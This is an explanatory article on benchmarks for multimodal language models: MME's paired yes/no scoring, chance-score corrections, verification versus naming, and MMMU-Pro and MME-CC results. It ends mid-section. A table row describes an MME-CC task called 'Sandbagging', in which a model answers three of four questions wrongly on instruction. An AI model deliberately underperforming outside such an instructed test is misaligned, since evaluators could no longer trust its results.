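# Benchmarks of reasoning and hallucination in multimodal language models, and what they leave unmeasured

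## Multimodal models and the abilities their benchmarks test

A multimodal language model takes images as well as text as input and answers in text. Examples include OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen-VL series. Research papers call these models MLLMs, LVLMs or VLMs. Researchers compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of images and questions with the answers that count as correct. The number of benchmarks has grown quickly since 2023. *A Survey on Benchmarks of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reviews 200 of them.

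The best-known benchmarks test general ability, reasoning about images, or hallucination, a model's tendency to describe things that are not in an image. Some researchers object that scores on these tests are a poor measure of two simpler abilities, reading off what an image shows and naming what is in it. Whether they are right depends partly on how the models work and partly on how benchmarks score answers.

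### From image to answer

Most multimodal models consist of a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. Suppose that a user uploads a photograph of two small brown birds on the rim of a red flowerpot and asks how many birds there are. The photograph arrives as a grid of pixels, each with three colour values. The vision encoder cuts the grid into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes the patch in the context of the whole image. An image of 256 by 256 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, yields 256 vectors. The projector then converts each vector into the format that the language model uses for words. In LLaVA, an influential open model that *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced, the projector was a single matrix $W$. If $Z_v$ stands for the output of the encoder, the projected vectors were simply

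$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

The language model receives the image vectors $H_v$ and the vectors of the question $H_q$ as one sequence. It generates the answer $Y$ token by token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Li, Lu and colleagues write the probability of an answer of $L$ tokens as

$$p(Y \mid H_v, H_q) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(y_i \mid H_v, H_q, y_{<i})$$

Each token thus depends on the image, the question and the tokens before it, but the formula doesn't guarantee that the image has much influence. If the question and earlier tokens make one continuation very likely, the model can produce it regardless of what the image shows.

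The parts differ greatly in size. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, joined a vision encoder of about 400 million parameters to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion, and trained only a 50-million-parameter projector between them. They also used a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to find where recognition happens. The probe separated object from background in the projector's output with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All 78 layers of the language model together added at most 0.03. At least in that system, the coarse content of an image was available before the language model processed it. However, separating object from background is much easier than distinguishing one species from another.

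*From Pixels to Words* (2026) argues that the usual encoders keep the general meaning of an image but discard texture and fine spatial structure, which the language model cannot recover. The three-part design is still the most common, but some models avoid this problem by feeding pixel patches to the language model without a separate pretrained encoder. *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) lists Fuyu-8B, EVE, NEO, Gemma4-12B and Inkling among them. According to *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026), a pretrained encoder mainly supplies information about layout, and models without one learn it themselves at production scale.

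### Contrastive models and supervised classifiers

Computer vision systems could name objects long before multimodal models existed. A supervised classifier is a network trained on labelled images to choose one class from a fixed list. It has one output per class and chooses the class with the highest output. If the list contains "house sparrow" but not "tree sparrow", the classifier cannot label a photograph of a tree sparrow correctly. Adding a class requires more labelled images and more training.

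Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, removed the fixed list. Their model, CLIP, is a contrastive model, meaning that it scores how well an image and a text match. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, which the team trained together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. A training batch of $N$ pairs allows $N^2$ combinations of image and text. Training raises the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ false ones. To classify a photograph, one writes a short text for each candidate class, such as "a photo of a tree sparrow", and picks the class $c$ whose text vector $g(t_c)$ lies closest in direction to the image vector $f(x)$:

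$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_c \, \cos\big(f(x),\, g(t_c)\big)$$

In this way CLIP matched the accuracy of a standard supervised network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer family of models, which learn by classifying each possible pairing of image and text in the batch separately as a match or not.

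Many multimodal models use the image encoder of CLIP or SigLIP as their vision encoder. Paired with its original text encoder, this component can already classify images, but its output takes a different form from the multimodal model's. *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (Zhang, Unell and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a photograph of a fish. CLIP returns a match score for each candidate class, 0.83 for salmon, 0.46 for catfish and 0.84 for tench, so its answer is tench. The multimodal model returns a sentence about a man holding a salmon, which someone must then match to a class.

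### Four questions about one photograph

The two birds on the flowerpot are Eurasian tree sparrows. They have a chestnut crown and a black spot on a white cheek, whereas a male house sparrow has a grey crown and no spot. Four questions about the two birds illustrate the abilities that the benchmarks test.

Questions about a photograph of birds can test different abilities. "How many birds are there?" tests base perception, which is recognising objects, number, position, colour or text without outside knowledge or several steps of inference. "What species are they?" tests classification, which is assigning an image or object to a category. "Do males and females of this species look alike?" tests what *MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls cognition, which is combining what is seen with knowledge or inference. The answer is yes for tree sparrows and no for house sparrows. If the photograph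 contains no bird feeder, "Is there a bird feeder in the image?" tests for object hallucination, because a model that answers "yes" has reported an object that is not there.

These abilities are hard to separate, and much of the later dispute comes from that. To tell a tree sparrow from a house sparrow, a model must detect the cheek spot and know that it marks a tree sparrow. A wrong answer does not show whether the model missed the spot or did not know what it meant. MME counts the recognition of film posters, celebrities and landmarks as perception, although Fu, Chen and colleagues accept that such tasks test knowledge. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Multimodal Benchmarks*, use a narrower category, "low-level perception", which covers attributes such as colour, lighting and blur and requires neither reasoning nor external knowledge.

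Cognition questions depend on earlier steps, and a mistake in any of them can lead to a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues give the example of judging whether a mushroom is poisonous, which requires identifying the species first. Similarly, a model that fails the question about male and female sparrows may know a lot about sparrows but have misidentified the bird.

Hallucination also overlaps with perception. The invented feeder is a wrong answer to a perception question, and *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) treats hallucination as a perception issue. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MME-Survey*, attribute it to both insufficient visual ability and biases from unbalanced training data. Garden birds and feeders often appear together in photographs and captions, so a model could answer "yes" because of that association, even when its encoder has captured the scene well.

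### Answer formats and chance scores

A benchmark also has to fix the form of the answer, and the form determines how much a model can earn by guessing.

| Format | Example for the sparrow photograph | Score from random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | "Is there a bird feeder in the image?" | 50% |
| Multiple choice, 4 options | "Tree sparrow, house sparrow, dunnock or wren?" | 25% |
| Multiple choice, 26 options | The same question with 26 names | 3.8% |
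| Choice from 1,000 classes | The same question with the full class list | 0.1% |
| Short answer | "What species are the birds?" | Near zero, unless a few answers are very common |
| Free description | "Describe the image." | No fixed value; it depends on the grading |

Chance scores on real benchmarks are often not round numbers because the number of answer options varies between questions. Lee and colleagues list chance scores of 26.4% for MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images; 12.2% for MMMU-Pro, its harder successor; and 41.9% for the single-image tasks of BLINK, a test of quick visual judgements. A score of 50% is therefore about 38 percentage points above chance on MMMU-Pro but only about 8 points above chance on those BLINK tasks.

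A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If a model can answer a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest with chance $c$ of success, its expected score is $s = k + (1-k)c$, and so

$$k = \frac{s - c}{1 - c}$$

A score of 75% then means that the model can really answer 50% of the questions in a yes-or-no test, 67% with four options and 74% with 26. This calculation is idealised, because a model that can rule out two of four options guesses better than chance, and some models lean towards "yes" or a particular option letter. MMBench, a multiple-choice benchmark, counters the preference for letters by repeating each question with the options shuffled and giving credit only if the model is right every time. A model that guessed independently four times among four options would have a 1 in 256 chance of getting credit.

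Open formats reduce the reward for guessing but make grading harder. A script that requires an exact match with "tree sparrow" would reject "Passer montanus", the bird's scientific name. A human or another language model has to grade free descriptions, and Fu, Zhang and colleagues note that different language models sometimes give completely different verdicts on the same outputs.

Formats also differ in whether the question supplies the label, which the chance score does not capture. "Is this a tree sparrow?" is a verification question, which supplies the label and asks for yes or no. "What species is this?" is a naming question, which requires the model to produce the label itself. A model with only a rough idea of sparrows might pass the verification question but answer the naming question with "sparrow" or "house sparrow". Success at naming does not guarantee success at verification,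 because leading questions can mislead a model into confirming an object it would not have mentioned unprompted.

Multiple choice lies between the two. The right label is among the options, and the difficulty depends on the wrong ones, called distractors. Choosing "tree sparrow" over heron, penguin and ostrich takes little more than recognising a small bird, while choosing it over three other sparrows is close to naming the species unaided. *Revisiting MLLMs* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) used 26 options to make guessing harder, but drew the 25 distractors at random from the dataset's classes. In a dataset of only birds, the distractors are still 25 other birds, but in a general dataset most of them will be easy to dismiss.

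### The benchmarks of 2023 and how surveys sorted them

In 2023, Fu, Chen and colleagues argued that existing tests were inadequate for the new models. Older datasets for image captions and visual questions did not capture abilities such as writing a poem about an image, and developers could no longer be sure that a model had not trained on the test data. New collections of open-ended questions were either unavailable to the public or very small, in one case 50 images. Other tests covered a single topic, such as hallucination. The team therefore built MME, a broad test with hand-written yes-or-no questions. This format made scoring easy and objective, but every question also included its own label. MMBench and SEED-Bench, which followed soon after, used multiple choice for much the same practical reasons.

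By 2024 there were enough benchmarks for surveys to classify them. Li, Lu and colleagues sorted 200 into five groups: perception and understanding, cognition and reasoning, specific domains such as medicine, key capabilities, and other modalities such as video. They put hallucination under key capabilities, with conversation and trustworthiness. Fu, Zhang and colleagues used three groups: foundational capabilities, "model self-analysis" and extended applications. They put hallucination under self-analysis, with bias and safety. Both surveys therefore separate POPE, a hallucination benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if a named object is in an image, from perception benchmarks. MME uses the same kind of question but scores it as perception.

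Neither survey gives ordinary image classification its own heading, though it appears under others. Fu, Zhang and colleagues describe LVLM-eHub, which combined 47 existing benchmarks and on which multimodal models were well behind supervised ones at image classification. They also describe FOCI, which requires the specific breed of a dog where a coarser test would accept "dog".

### The claim in two parts

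The objection to current benchmarks combines two claims that need different evidence. One is that these benchmarks rarely test perception and classification. Liu and colleagues call basic visual tasks such as image classification "conspicuously underexplored" in the evaluation of multimodal models. The claim looks doubtful for perception, since ten of MME's fourteen subtasks are labeled as perception and both surveys treat it as fundamental. It is more plausible for classification, although LVLM-eHub and FOCI are clear exceptions.

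The other claim is that benchmarks do test these abilities, but in a form that cannot show them. *The Percept-V Challenge* (2025) criticises tests that mix perception with reasoning and specialised knowledge, because a single score covers all of them. In an experiment in *Do You See Me* (2025), questions required both perception and reasoning. Accuracy on the final answer could hide failures of perception, and perception errors were as common as reasoning errors among the wrong answers. The answer format is a related problem. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) traced contradictory findings about how well these models classify images to differences in how studies posed the question and processed the reply.

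Counting benchmarks can settle the claim about neglect. The claim about form is harder to test, because it requires giving the same models tasks that isolate perception or require them to produce a name, then checking whether the results differ from what their scores on familiar benchmarks would suggest.

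## How MME scores perception and cognition

MME is a useful test case for both claims because most of its subtasks test perception and every question includes the label. In 2023, Fu and colleagues tested 30 models on its ten perception and four cognition subtasks.

### Two questions for each image

For each image, the team wrote two short questions, one with the correct answer yes and one with the correct answer no. Both end with an instruction to answer yes or no. A pair for the photograph of the tree sparrows might be "Are there two birds in the image?" and "Are there three birds in the image?" For the existence, count, position and colour subtasks, the team took images from COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. They wrote new questions instead of reusing COCO's labels, so that models could not have seen the answers in training. A reply that does not begin with "yes" or "no"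 counts as wrong, even if it describes the image correctly. The team also tried multiple-choice questions but found these might be too complex for models of the time to follow.

MME combines two measures. Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Accuracy+ is the share of images for which it answers both questions correctly. If a subtask has $n$ images, and a model answers $c$ questions correctly and gets both questions right on $b$ images, its score is

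$$S = 100\left(\frac{c}{2n} + \frac{b}{n}\right)$$

The maximum is 200 per subtask, so 2,000 for perception, 800 for cognition and 2,800 overall.

A model that guesses at random has an expected accuracy of 50% and an expected accuracy+ of 25%, which gives 75 points per subtask. A model that always answers "yes", or always answers "no", gets only one of the two questions right for every image, which gives 50 points. Pairing the questions therefore makes a constant answer score lower than guessing, whereas the two would score the same on plain accuracy. Across all 14 subtasks, guessing earns an expected 1,050 points. Some papers, such as *PEAR* (2026), report the MME total as a percentage of 2,800, and on that scale random guessing scores 37.5%.

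Several models from 2023 gave nearly the same answer to every question. PandaGPT scored exactly 50% on accuracy and zero on accuracy+ for count, position, colour and text. Fu and colleagues attribute this pattern to hallucination, in which models answer "yes" whenever a question mentions an object. This tendency also distorts results on POPE. A model that always answered "no" would get the same accuracy and accuracy+ as one that always answered "yes".

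Accuracy+ also exposes inconsistency in stronger models. GPT-4V, OpenAI's first GPT-4 model with image input, scored 65% accuracy and 30% accuracy+ on position. With 30 images, it answered 39 of 60 questions correctly, but got both questions right on only nine images. On each of the other 21, it got exactly one right. Because the two correct answers are opposites, this normally happens when a model gives the same answer to both, so accuracy alone would have overstated GPT-4V's ability to judge position.

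### What one question is worth

Every subtask contributes up to 200 points, but the number of images per subtask varies from 20 to 200. When a model answers only one of an image's two questions correctly, the wrong answer lowers both measures and reduces the subtask score by $150/n$ points, where $n$ is the number of images in the subtask.

| Subtask | Type | Images | Points lost for one wrong answer | Best score in 2023 |
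|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Perception | 30 | 5.0 | 195.0 (five models) |
| Count | Perception | 30 | 5.0 | 163.3 (Muffin) |
| Position | Perception | 30 | 5.0 | 153.3 (Lion, SPHINX) |
| Colour | Perception | 30 | 5.0 | 185.0 (InfMLLM) |
| Text | Perception | 20 | 7.5 | 185.0 (GPT-4V) |
| Film posters | Perception | 147 | 1.0 | 192.2 (GPT-4V) |
| Celebrities | Perception | 170 | 0.9 | 179.1 (WeMM) |
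| Scenes | Perception | 200 | 0.75 | 176.3 (WeMM) |
| Landmarks | Perception | 200 | 0.75 | 173.0 (Lion) |
| Artworks | Perception | 200 | 0.75 | 156.0 (WeMM) |
| Commonsense reasoning | Cognition | 70 | 2.1 | 142.1 (GPT-4V) |
| Numerical calculation | Cognition | 20 | 7.5 | 130.0 (GPT-4V) |
| Text translation | Cognition | 20 | 7.5 | 147.5 (Lion, Qwen-VL-Chat) |
| Code reasoning | Cognition | 20 | 7.5 | 170.0 (GPT-4V) |

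The five models that tied at 195 on existence each missed one question out of 60, and those at 190 missed two. One mistake in reading text lowers a model's score as much as ten mistakes on landmarks.

Such small samples make the scores noisy. If a model answers each question correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, its expected score on a subtask is $100(p + p^2)$. For $p = 0.9$ this is 171 points, with a standard error of about 11 points on a 30-image subtask and about 4 on a 200-image one. The expected perception total is 1,710, with a standard error of about 28. Models tend to fail on the same hard questions, so the difference between two models' scores is usually less noisy than it would be if each model answered a separate sample of questions. Even so, a gap of 10 or 20 points between two perception totals is weak evidence that one model perceives better than the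 other.

### How much of MME tests perception

The perception subtasks contain 1,057 of MME's 1,187 images, or 89%. The claim that general benchmarks neglect perception is therefore wrong about MME, one of the most widely used.

If perception means only base perception, it accounts for 140 images, 12% of the total, across existence, count, position, colour and text. The five subtasks that Fu and colleagues call "fine-grained recognition" (posters, celebrities, scenes, landmarks and artworks) have 917 images, or 77%. These subtasks depend on knowledge and are close to classification, since the model has to connect an image with a particular film, person or place. None covers animal or plant species, so MME has no equivalent of the question about the tree sparrows.

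The two groups each contribute up to 1,000 points to the perception total. Readers can estimate base perception by adding up the first five subtask scores, but each score is based on only 20 or 30 images. Some papers report only the total, so readers can't separate out these scores.

### The results of 2023 and GPT-4V's zero

WeMM led on perception in 2023 with 1,621.66 points, followed by InfMLLM with 1,567.99 and SPHINX with 1,560.15. WeMM's accuracy averaged 87% across the ten perception subtasks. Among the subtasks on objects, models did best on existence and worst on position. GPT-4V led on cognition with 517.14 points, ahead of Lion with 445.71 and WeMM with 445.00. No model reached 150 on commonsense reasoning, calculation or translation, although the calculations were simple additions and multiplications.

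GPT-4V ranked only tenth on perception, with 1,409.43 points, partly because it scored zero on the celebrity subtask. In this subtask, a red box marks an actor in the image, and the question asks whether a given name is that actor's. According to Fu and colleagues, GPT-4V refused to answer questions about individuals.

The numbers support this explanation. A model that could not recognise a single face would get 170 of the 340 questions right by always answering "yes", and about as many by guessing. It could score zero only by answering every question wrongly, which would require recognising the faces, or by giving replies that do not begin with "yes" or "no". MME counts such replies, including refusals, as mistakes.

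GPT-4V's perception total partly measured which questions it would answer, and declining those about celebrities lowered its rank considerably. Over the other nine perception subtasks, it comes second, behind WeMM (1,442.54 points) and slightly ahead of InfMLLM (1,406.52). On perception and cognition combined, it ranks third with the celebrity subtask and first without it. Even random guessing on celebrities would have earned it about 75 points and moved it from tenth to eighth on perception. GPT-4V also declined some questions about art in private collections, which lowered its artwork score.

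Cognition scores are ambiguous in a different way. Fu and colleagues show a model that calculated the right result and then gave the wrong yes-or-no answer. In another reply, a model recognised that a photograph did not show an office but still answered "yes" when asked whether it did. Both replies lose the same points as one that misreads the image. In their 2024 survey, Fu and colleagues themselves object that grading only final answers ignores the reasoning behind them.

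### Why verification does not establish naming

The claim about form is stronger. A simple calculation shows how far apart verifying a supplied label and naming an object can be.

Suppose that a model always accepts the correct label for an image and wrongly accepts an absent label 1% of the time. On an MME subtask its expected accuracy is 99.5% and its expected accuracy+ is 99%, so it scores 198.5 out of 200. Now suppose that someone uses the same model to name the object in an image by asking about each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes in turn. The model accepts the correct class, but it also accepts an average of

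$$999 \times 0.01 \approx 10$$

wrong ones. If it then picks at random among the classes it has accepted, it names the object correctly only about 10% of the time. The chance that it rejects all 999 wrong classes is $0.99^{999}$, or about 1 in 23,000. For an even chance of rejecting them all, its rate of false acceptance would have to be below 0.07%.

The average of ten depends only on the 1% rate holding across the whole list. The other figures also assume that errors are independent, so that accepting one wrong class does not make accepting another more likely. Real errors probably cluster among similar classes. A model shown a tree sparrow will almost always reject "teapot" but may accept several other small brown birds. Some images would then get many wrong labels and others none, so the model would name more images correctly than the calculation suggests.

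MME is also too small to detect error rates this low. A subtask with 30 images has 30 questions whose correct answer is no. A model with a false acceptance rate of 1% has a 74% chance of answering them all correctly. A perfect score on these questions is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as 9.5%, which would mean about 95 wrong classes per image on ImageNet.

A defender of verification can reply that a model could name an object by choosing the label for which it gives "yes" the highest probability. That label may be the correct one even if the model also answers "yes" to ten wrong labels.

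Some evidence suggests that checking options one at a time can help a model choose among them. *Binary Verification for Zero-Shot Vision* (2025) compared separate true-or-false questions about each option with a single multiple-choice question. The separate questions gave better results in finding the object that a phrase describes, even when the multiple-choice method took a majority vote over several answers. In *Large Language Models Facilitate Vision Reflection in Image Classification*, An, Kim and Yoon (2025) had a specialised vision model propose its five most likely classes for an ImageNet photograph. When the vision model was unsure, a multimodal model checked the candidates in order and stopped at the first one it accepted. This improved accuracy, although multimodal models in earlier studies had named ImageNet classes less accurately than specialised ones. In one example, GPT-4V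 rejected the label "bathing cap" because the man's cap looked like part of a uniform. However, a list of five that includes the right label has only four wrong ones, so false acceptances matter far less than in a list of 1,000.

Ranking by probability can also fail. *SAGE* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to pick the image of Stobhill Hospital from several candidates. One wrong candidate showed a sign reading "Moorgreen Hospital". When asked whether the sign identified Stobhill Hospital, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.986, and the wrong image averaged 0.99, against almost zero for the right one. *CLOSE* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B's "yes" probabilities are often so close to 1 that they tie exactly at ordinary numerical precision, so the researchers had to calculate them more precisely. MME records only the word at the start of the reply, so its scores don't show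 whether the correct label would have ranked first.

Researchers sometimes choose yes-or-no questions despite knowing their limits, because open answers are hard to grade. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognised particular plants, animals, people and landmarks. They first asked open questions such as "What is the plant in the image?" but had trouble evaluating the replies. They switched to four yes-or-no questions, one with the correct name and three with wrong names of the same type, such as other mammals for a mammal. A model had to answer all four correctly. Random guessing passes this check 6% of the time, compared with 25% for an MME pair. But a model that accepts the correct name and has a false acceptance rate of 1% would still pass 97% of the time.

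### Does MME predict classification in practice?

The calculation shows that a high MME score does not guarantee good classification, but the two may still be related. Liu and colleagues reported MME perception scores for the same ten models they tested on 26-option classification. In their figures, the correlation between the MME score and average accuracy is 0.69 for four general image collections and 0.77 for six fine-grained ones, which cover narrow domains such as birds, cars and flowers. With only ten models, the second correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.3 and 0.9. Newer models also tend to be better at everything, which would produce some correlation between almost any two benchmarks.

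Individual models can differ greatly from the trend. DeepSeek-VL scored slightly below LLaVA-1.5 on MME perception (1,483 versus 1,507), but it averaged 70% on the fine-grained classification collections, while LLaVA-1.5 averaged only 47%.

MME and Liu and colleagues both used images from the Google Landmarks collection, so their results can be used to compare yes-or-no questions with questions that offer 26 options. In MME, a LLaVA model answered 90% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, or 80% after the correction for guessing. With 26 options, LLaVA-1.5 got 54.5%, or 53% after correction. Qwen-VL's corrected scores were much closer, at 76% in MME and 73% with 26 options. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different versions of the models and different samples of images, but it suggests that the gap between verifying a label and selecting it varies greatly from model to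 model.

### MME in 2026

Researchers still use MME, which Fu and colleagues released in 2023 and formally published in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. (The similarly named MME-CC is a separate benchmark of visual reasoning.) *UniSpark* (November 2026) reports MME scores for a new model that both interprets and generates images, and for 25 others. *Learning from Another Angle* (November 2026) gives perception and cognition scores for the older Qwen2.5-VL. The table compares some of these results with those from 2023.

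| Model | Perception (of 2,000) | Cognition (of 800) | Total (of 2,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, 2023 | 1,409.4 | 517.1 | 1,926.6 |
| WeMM, 2023 | 1,621.7 | 445.0 | 2,066.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1,715 | 612 | 2,327 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1,748.7 | 690.4 | 2,439.1 |
| UniSpark | 1,766.0 | 704.3 | 2,470.3 |

If accuracy were the same on every perception subtask, UniSpark's score would correspond to about 92% of questions correct, and WeMM's 2023 score to about 87%. UniSpark closed about two thirds of the gap between the best 2023 score and the maximum on cognition, but less than two fifths on perception.

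UniSpark beats Qwen3.5-9B on MME cognition, whose questions were designed for the models of 2023. But it trails Qwen3.5-9B by 2.4 points on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, and by 6.2 on MM-Vet, which tests several skills in combination. MME cognition scores therefore don't show that reasoning is nearly solved in models of this size.

As scores have risen, the differences that papers report have shrunk. *Learning from Another Angle* tests a method that trains a model on rotated images while it is in use. The method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's MME total from 2,327 to 2,329, a smaller change than the five points usually lost for a single wrong answer in a 30-image subtask. In *Test-Time Latent Computation to Improve Visual Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran some of a model's layers a second time, choosing those with the most attention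 on the image. The total for Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 2,368.8 to 2,409.3. When they repeated randomly chosen layers instead, it rose to 2,416.6. The extra computation may have helped, but the MME result is no evidence that choosing layers by their attention to the image did.

Other papers use MME to check that a change to a model has not damaged its general ability. *ReTrace* (2026) reports MME totals for models that keep only 11% to 50% of the vectors representing an image. *Beyond Logits* (2026) uses the full benchmark to evaluate a method for reducing hallucination.

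MME is better suited to detecting large effects. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested models on images compressed to various degrees. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost an average of 522 points on MME perception with JPEG compression, and 94 with RDEIC, a method that uses a generative model to restore the image. Losses of hundreds of points are much larger than the noise, and they show that MME's perception score depends heavily on what a model can see in the image.

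## How much visual reasoning benchmarks depend on seeing

Most of MME's cognition questions need only a step or two of inference. Newer visual reasoning benchmarks have harder questions, such as ones on college-level science or the shortest path through a maze, but they too usually give credit only for the final answer. A high score doesn't necessarily show good perception, even though a model that can't read a diagram should struggle to reason about it. Models can answer some questions without the image, and they can misread an image and still give the right answer.

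### MMMU and MathVista

Yue, Ni and colleagues introduced MMMU in 2023. It has about 11,500 questions in 30 college subjects, from art and business to medicine and engineering. A sample question in Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026) asks what best explains a trend shown in an image. The options are migration to Central Asia, the spread of disease along the Silk Road, Mongol invasions, and famine after crop failures. A model has to read the trend off the image and know enough history to recognise its cause. Most questions are multiple choice, so a script can grade them by comparing the chosen letter with the correct one.

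MathVista, which Lu, Bansal and colleagues introduced in the same year, has 6,141 mathematical problems about charts, geometry diagrams, function plots and puzzles from IQ tests. Some are multiple choice, while others require a number or a short text. A language model extracts the final answer from each reply, and a script compares it with the correct one. Neither benchmark checks what the tested model read from the image.

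The harder MMMU-Pro no longer separates the leading models. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, has stopped running it on new releases because it is saturated. In its ranking of 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led with 90.64%, and 23 models scored between 86% and 91%. The standard deviation of a score is about one percentage point. Artificial Analysis' *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* includes newer models but shows no further progress, with GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon both at 89%. On MathVista, OpenAI had already reported 86.8% for its model o3 in April 2025, compared with the roughly 60% that Lu and colleagues had measured for human participants.

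Vals AI concludes that the best models are now slightly ahead of the best human experts, who scored 88.6%. The comparison is loose because the experts took the original MMMU, while the models took a version of MMMU-Pro with four options per question instead of the usual ten or so. Random guessing earns about 25% on that version, and correcting for it lowers the top score from 90.6% to 87.5%.

Some of the low scores in the same ranking probably have nothing to do with vision or reasoning. Qwen 3.5 Plus scored 22.77%, below random guessing, while the cheaper Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 81.91%. Vals AI limits the length of replies and requires the chosen letter on the last line. Qwen 3.5 Plus may have run out of space or used the wrong format, which would have lowered its score much as refusals lowered GPT-4V's on MME.

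### MME-CC and its eleven tasks

*MME-CC* (2025), from ByteDance and Nanjing University, criticises MMMU and MathVista for relying too much on reasoning in text. All the information needed to solve its 1,173 questions is in the images.

| Category | Task | What the model must do | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Satellite image matching | Find where two street photographs were taken on a satellite map | 101 |
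| Spatial | Indoor directions | Work out which way a view of a room faces | 113 |
| Spatial | Indoor counting | Count furniture across several views without counting any piece twice | 105 |
| Geometric | Gomoku variation | Find the winning move in a five-in-a-row game with mixed pieces | 122 |
| Geometric | Unblock Me | Find the fewest moves that free a block | 99 |
| Geometric | Maze | List the digits on the shortest path | 194 |
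| Geometric | Jigsaw | Match loose pieces to the gaps in a puzzle | 141 |
| Geometric | Chart modification | Work out a chart's values after an edit | 49 |
| Visual knowledge | Sandbagging | Answer one of four questions correctly and three wrongly, as instructed | 41 |
| Visual knowledge | Counterfactual instruction | Give the reverse of what the image shows | 60 |
| Visual knowledge | Finding the wrong answer | Spot the one false answer among four | 148 |

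The model writes a free-form answer. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compares the answer with a reference and scores it 0 or 1. Its scores agreed with those of human graders on 95% of a sample of 99 answers.

In November 2025, Gemini-2.5-Pro led the 16 tested models with 42.66%, followed by GPT-5 with 40.25%. Human participants scored 95.86% on a sample of 99 questions. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 74.63% on visual knowledge, 29.56% on geometric reasoning and 23.80% on spatial reasoning. No model exceeded 2% on the mazes. The overall score is the average of the three category scores, so visual knowledge accounts for 58% of Gemini-2.5-Pro's overall score even though it has only 21% of the questions.

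The team also made the benchmark hard on purpose. It ran leading models, including Gemini-2.5-Pro, on the candidate questions and removed about half of them for being too easy, redundant or ambiguous. The models' low scores therefore partly reflect this selection, although the human results show that people still found the questions easy.

Five of the models also appear in Vals AI's ranking:

| Model | MMMU-Pro | MME-CC |
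|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.50% | 40.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.34% | 42.66% |
| o4-mini | 79.67% | 35.00% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.39% | 32.14% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 62.16% | 26.88% |

MME-CC and MMMU-Pro rank these models in almost the same order, and only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swap places, though the versions and settings tested may differ slightly. MME-CC seems to be harder for them, but the total scores don't show that it measures a different ability. The MME-CC scores are also a year old, and the models that lead MMMU-Pro in late 2026 came out after the MME-CC study.

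### Answering without the image

A model doesn't need a photograph to answer a question that names the tree sparrow and asks whether males and females look alike. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?*, measured how common such questions are by giving models benchmark questions without the images. Gemini Pro still answered 42.9% of MMMU correctly. After correction for guessing, this means it could answer about 22% of the questions from the text alone.

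Chen and colleagues give two explanations. Some questions can be answered from the text and general knowledge alone, and others had probably leaked into the training data. One multimodal model, Sphinx-X-MoE, scored 43.6% on MMMU without images, far above its underlying language model's score. Its multimodal training must have added something that helped even without them, plausibly exposure to the questions.

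Chen and colleagues built MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions meant to require the image. They discarded questions that several of eight language models could answer without seeing the image, then had people check that the remaining questions needed it.

Yue and colleagues made similar changes when they turned MMMU into MMMU-Pro. According to LLM Stats' *MMMU-Pro*, they removed questions that models could answer from text alone, added more options, and created versions in which the question itself is part of the image. Models scored 16.8 to 26.9 percentage points lower on MMMU-Pro than on MMMU.

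It would be wrong to attribute this whole drop to questions that had not needed the image, because the extra options also made guessing harder. Suppose that a model can really answer 40% of the questions and guesses the rest. With the chance scores of 26.4% for MMMU and 12.2% for MMMU-Pro, its expected score falls from

$$0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.264 = 0.558$$

to

$$0.40 + 0.60 \times 0.122 = 0.473$$

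That is a drop of 8.5 points, although the model's visual input and knowledge are unchanged. Reading a question from an image also adds a separate task.

A text-only filter removes only the questions that the language models used for filtering can answer without the image. MMMU-Pro's filter used models from 2024, and current ones know much more, so they may be able to answer some of the remaining questions without the image. Testing today's leading models on MMMU-Pro without its images would show how much of a 90% score still depends on seeing them. But a model that answers a question correctly without the image may still use the image when it has one.

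### Misreading the image and still being right

Removing questions that don't need the image solves only the first problem. Suppose a question asks whether the flowerpot photograph shows fewer birds than another photograph, which shows seven. A model that counts three sparrows instead of two will still answer correctly.

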